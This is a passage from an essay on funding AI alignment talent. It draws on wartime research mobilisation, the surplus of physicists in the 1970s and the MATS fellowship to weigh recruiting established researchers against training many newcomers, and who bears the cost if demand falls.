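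The essay calls waiting for applications "pull" and recommends "push" instead. In push, a funder decides what research it needs, finds people doing similar work and asks what it would take for them to switch. For example, researchers who study how to verify agreements about AI have borrowed a theory by the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell about opponents who cheat only when they are unlikely to be caught. The essay reports no public sign that a safety funder had offered either cryptographer money to continue the work. It also suggests that funders persuade whole university research groups to change direction.

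The Second World War is a good precedent for moving existing experts onto urgent work, but a poor one for training large numbers of newcomers. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) studies the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that Vannevar Bush ran. By October 1941, before the United States had entered the war, the agency's research involved 78% of the country's leading physicists and 52% of its leading chemists. The agency had surveyed universities' laboratories and staff, and it preferred contractors who needed the fewest new people and the least new equipment.

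Meanwhile the war nearly stopped scientific training. In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his 1945 report to the president (reissued by the National Science Foundation, NSF 2023), Bush estimated that about 150,000 students had missed bachelor's degrees in science and technology, and that by 1955 the country would have 17,000 fewer people with advanced degrees. Pupils then leaving high school would not be ready for research until 1951, so he urged the armed forces to search their records for soldiers with scientific talent and send them back to their studies. The wartime projects succeeded by using up a stock of scientists that had taken decades to build, and the early postwar boom partly refilled it.

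Wartime laboratories trained some people on the job. The radar laboratory at MIT grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 staff, including students and recent graduates, and Gross and Sampat think the experience produced a generation of research managers. But these newcomers worked beside some of the best physicists in the country, who had put aside their own research. Alignment has few such people to work with its fellows unless funders first recruit them from elsewhere.

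Building the bomb was also an unusually well-defined goal. The agency transferred its atomic work to the Army in May 1943, after physicists produced a controlled chain reaction, and the Army turned it into an engineering project with one customer. Alignment researchers still disagree about which methods would work on much more capable systems. Gross and Sampat argue that the whole agency, with its dozens of programmes, is often a better model than the Manhattan Project. The agency backed several approaches at once when nobody knew which would succeed, including five ways of making material for the bomb.

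Recruiting established groups would also leave fewer researchers without a post when funding ends. A professor who takes a three-year alignment grant usually still has a university post afterwards, unlike a former fellow.

### A wide search for exceptional people

Even a surplus of junior researchers might be worth having if a few turn out to be extraordinary. 80,000 Hours describes talent as often "heavy-tailed", meaning the best people achieve far more than their peers. It reports that the few applicants who have what employers want tend to get several offers, and that the best candidate for a job is often much better than the second best.

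If one fellow in 100 contributes 50 times as much as each of the others, that person accounts for a third of the group's achievements. A programme that can't identify the person in advance has good reason to admit many people, and the weak link between MATS applications and later performance suggests that programmes often can't.

Bush's advisers made much the same argument in 1945, in the report that NSF reissued. They doubted that anyone could pick out future scientific leaders at the start, and proposed a broad base of able students followed by "successive skimmings of the cream of ability". Their plan offered 6,000 undergraduate scholarships a year but only 300 graduate fellowships. An undergraduate who went no further still had a degree useful in many careers. The advisers also warned that too much money for science could draw in talent the country needed elsewhere.

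This is a strong argument for a wide search, but the stages open to the most people should use the fewest resources per person. A short course lets thousands of people discover whether the subject suits them. Kidd also described how one MATS mentor, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, asks applicants to spend ten hours on a small research project. If 1,000 people did this, they would spend about as many hours as 21 fellows working full-time for 12 weeks. Some people who would do well over several months will do badly in ten hours, so programmes still need to take chances on their fellows, but not on everyone who applies.

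Exceptional people may also need the programmes least. Kidd said that MATS's main job with researchers like Nanda was to get out of their way. If such people would have entered the field anyway, doubling the number of places will add fewer of them than the simple arithmetic implies. The other 99 fellows in the example also bear much of the burden of a search that benefits them little.

### What surplus physicists gave to other fields

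Most of the physicists who left physics in the early 1970s went into useful fields such as engineering, biology or computing. CorpWatch's *They Tried to Outsmart Wall Street* dates the move into finance to the late 1970s. One person in the article estimated that a thousand physicists were working on Wall Street.

One of them, Emanuel Derman, trained as a particle physicist and moved into finance around 1985. Physics World's *The great escape to Wall Street* is about his memoir. Derman (2006) writes that the mathematics was not very different from what physicists already knew and that the intellectual satisfactions were comparable.

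It is less clear that everyone else gained. According to an article from the American Physical Society, critics have blamed physicists' financial models for crashes from 1987 to 2008. That may be unfair to the physicists, since banks chose how to use the models. But high pay in finance doesn't prove that the public got a good return on the doctorates it paid for. The fairest comparison is with what the same people would have done if they had trained as engineers or biologists from the start. Many would probably have contributed sooner, although some ideas seem to need an outsider.

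Alignment training could produce similar benefits. A former fellow who becomes a software engineer may notice a dangerous flaw that colleagues miss, and one who joins a regulator may ask an AI company better questions. MATS counts alumni who return to universities or industry as successes if their work becomes more relevant to alignment, or if they gain skills that later get them an alignment job. But 12 weeks of training gives people much less to take to other fields than a doctorate does, though it also means that less is lost when they leave.

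### Who pays if the deadline passes

The formula leaves out what happens to the 25 researchers after the third year. Some will have given up a lot to join. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that at least three of the experienced professionals interviewed had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. A 22-year-old fellow can probably recover from a wasted year more easily than they can.

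Funders could cover this risk themselves by promising each researcher a year's pay at the end. The cost per person would then be c + s × T + s, and the fund could hire 20 people for three years instead of 25. The chance of a three-year deadline needed to justify the larger group would rise from 25% to 40%. Anyone who thinks a later glut is acceptable should be willing to include this extra pay in the calculation, because otherwise the recruits bear the loss from the funder's decision.

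A glut can also make it harder to recruit people later. The Scientist's *Science Shortages* reports that the surplus of scientists and engineers lasted until about 1975. By 1980 employers again feared a shortage, because many students had avoided these subjects in the 1970s, and companies began offering engineering graduates large salaries. Quick training would help alignment recover faster, but only if people still believed the recruiters. Some of the professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had already noticed that organisations describe the work as urgent and then leave posts empty for months while hundreds of people apply.

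This matters most to funders who take the forecasts seriously. A 20% chance that the critical period ends by 2028 leaves an 80% chance that the field will still need new people after 2028.
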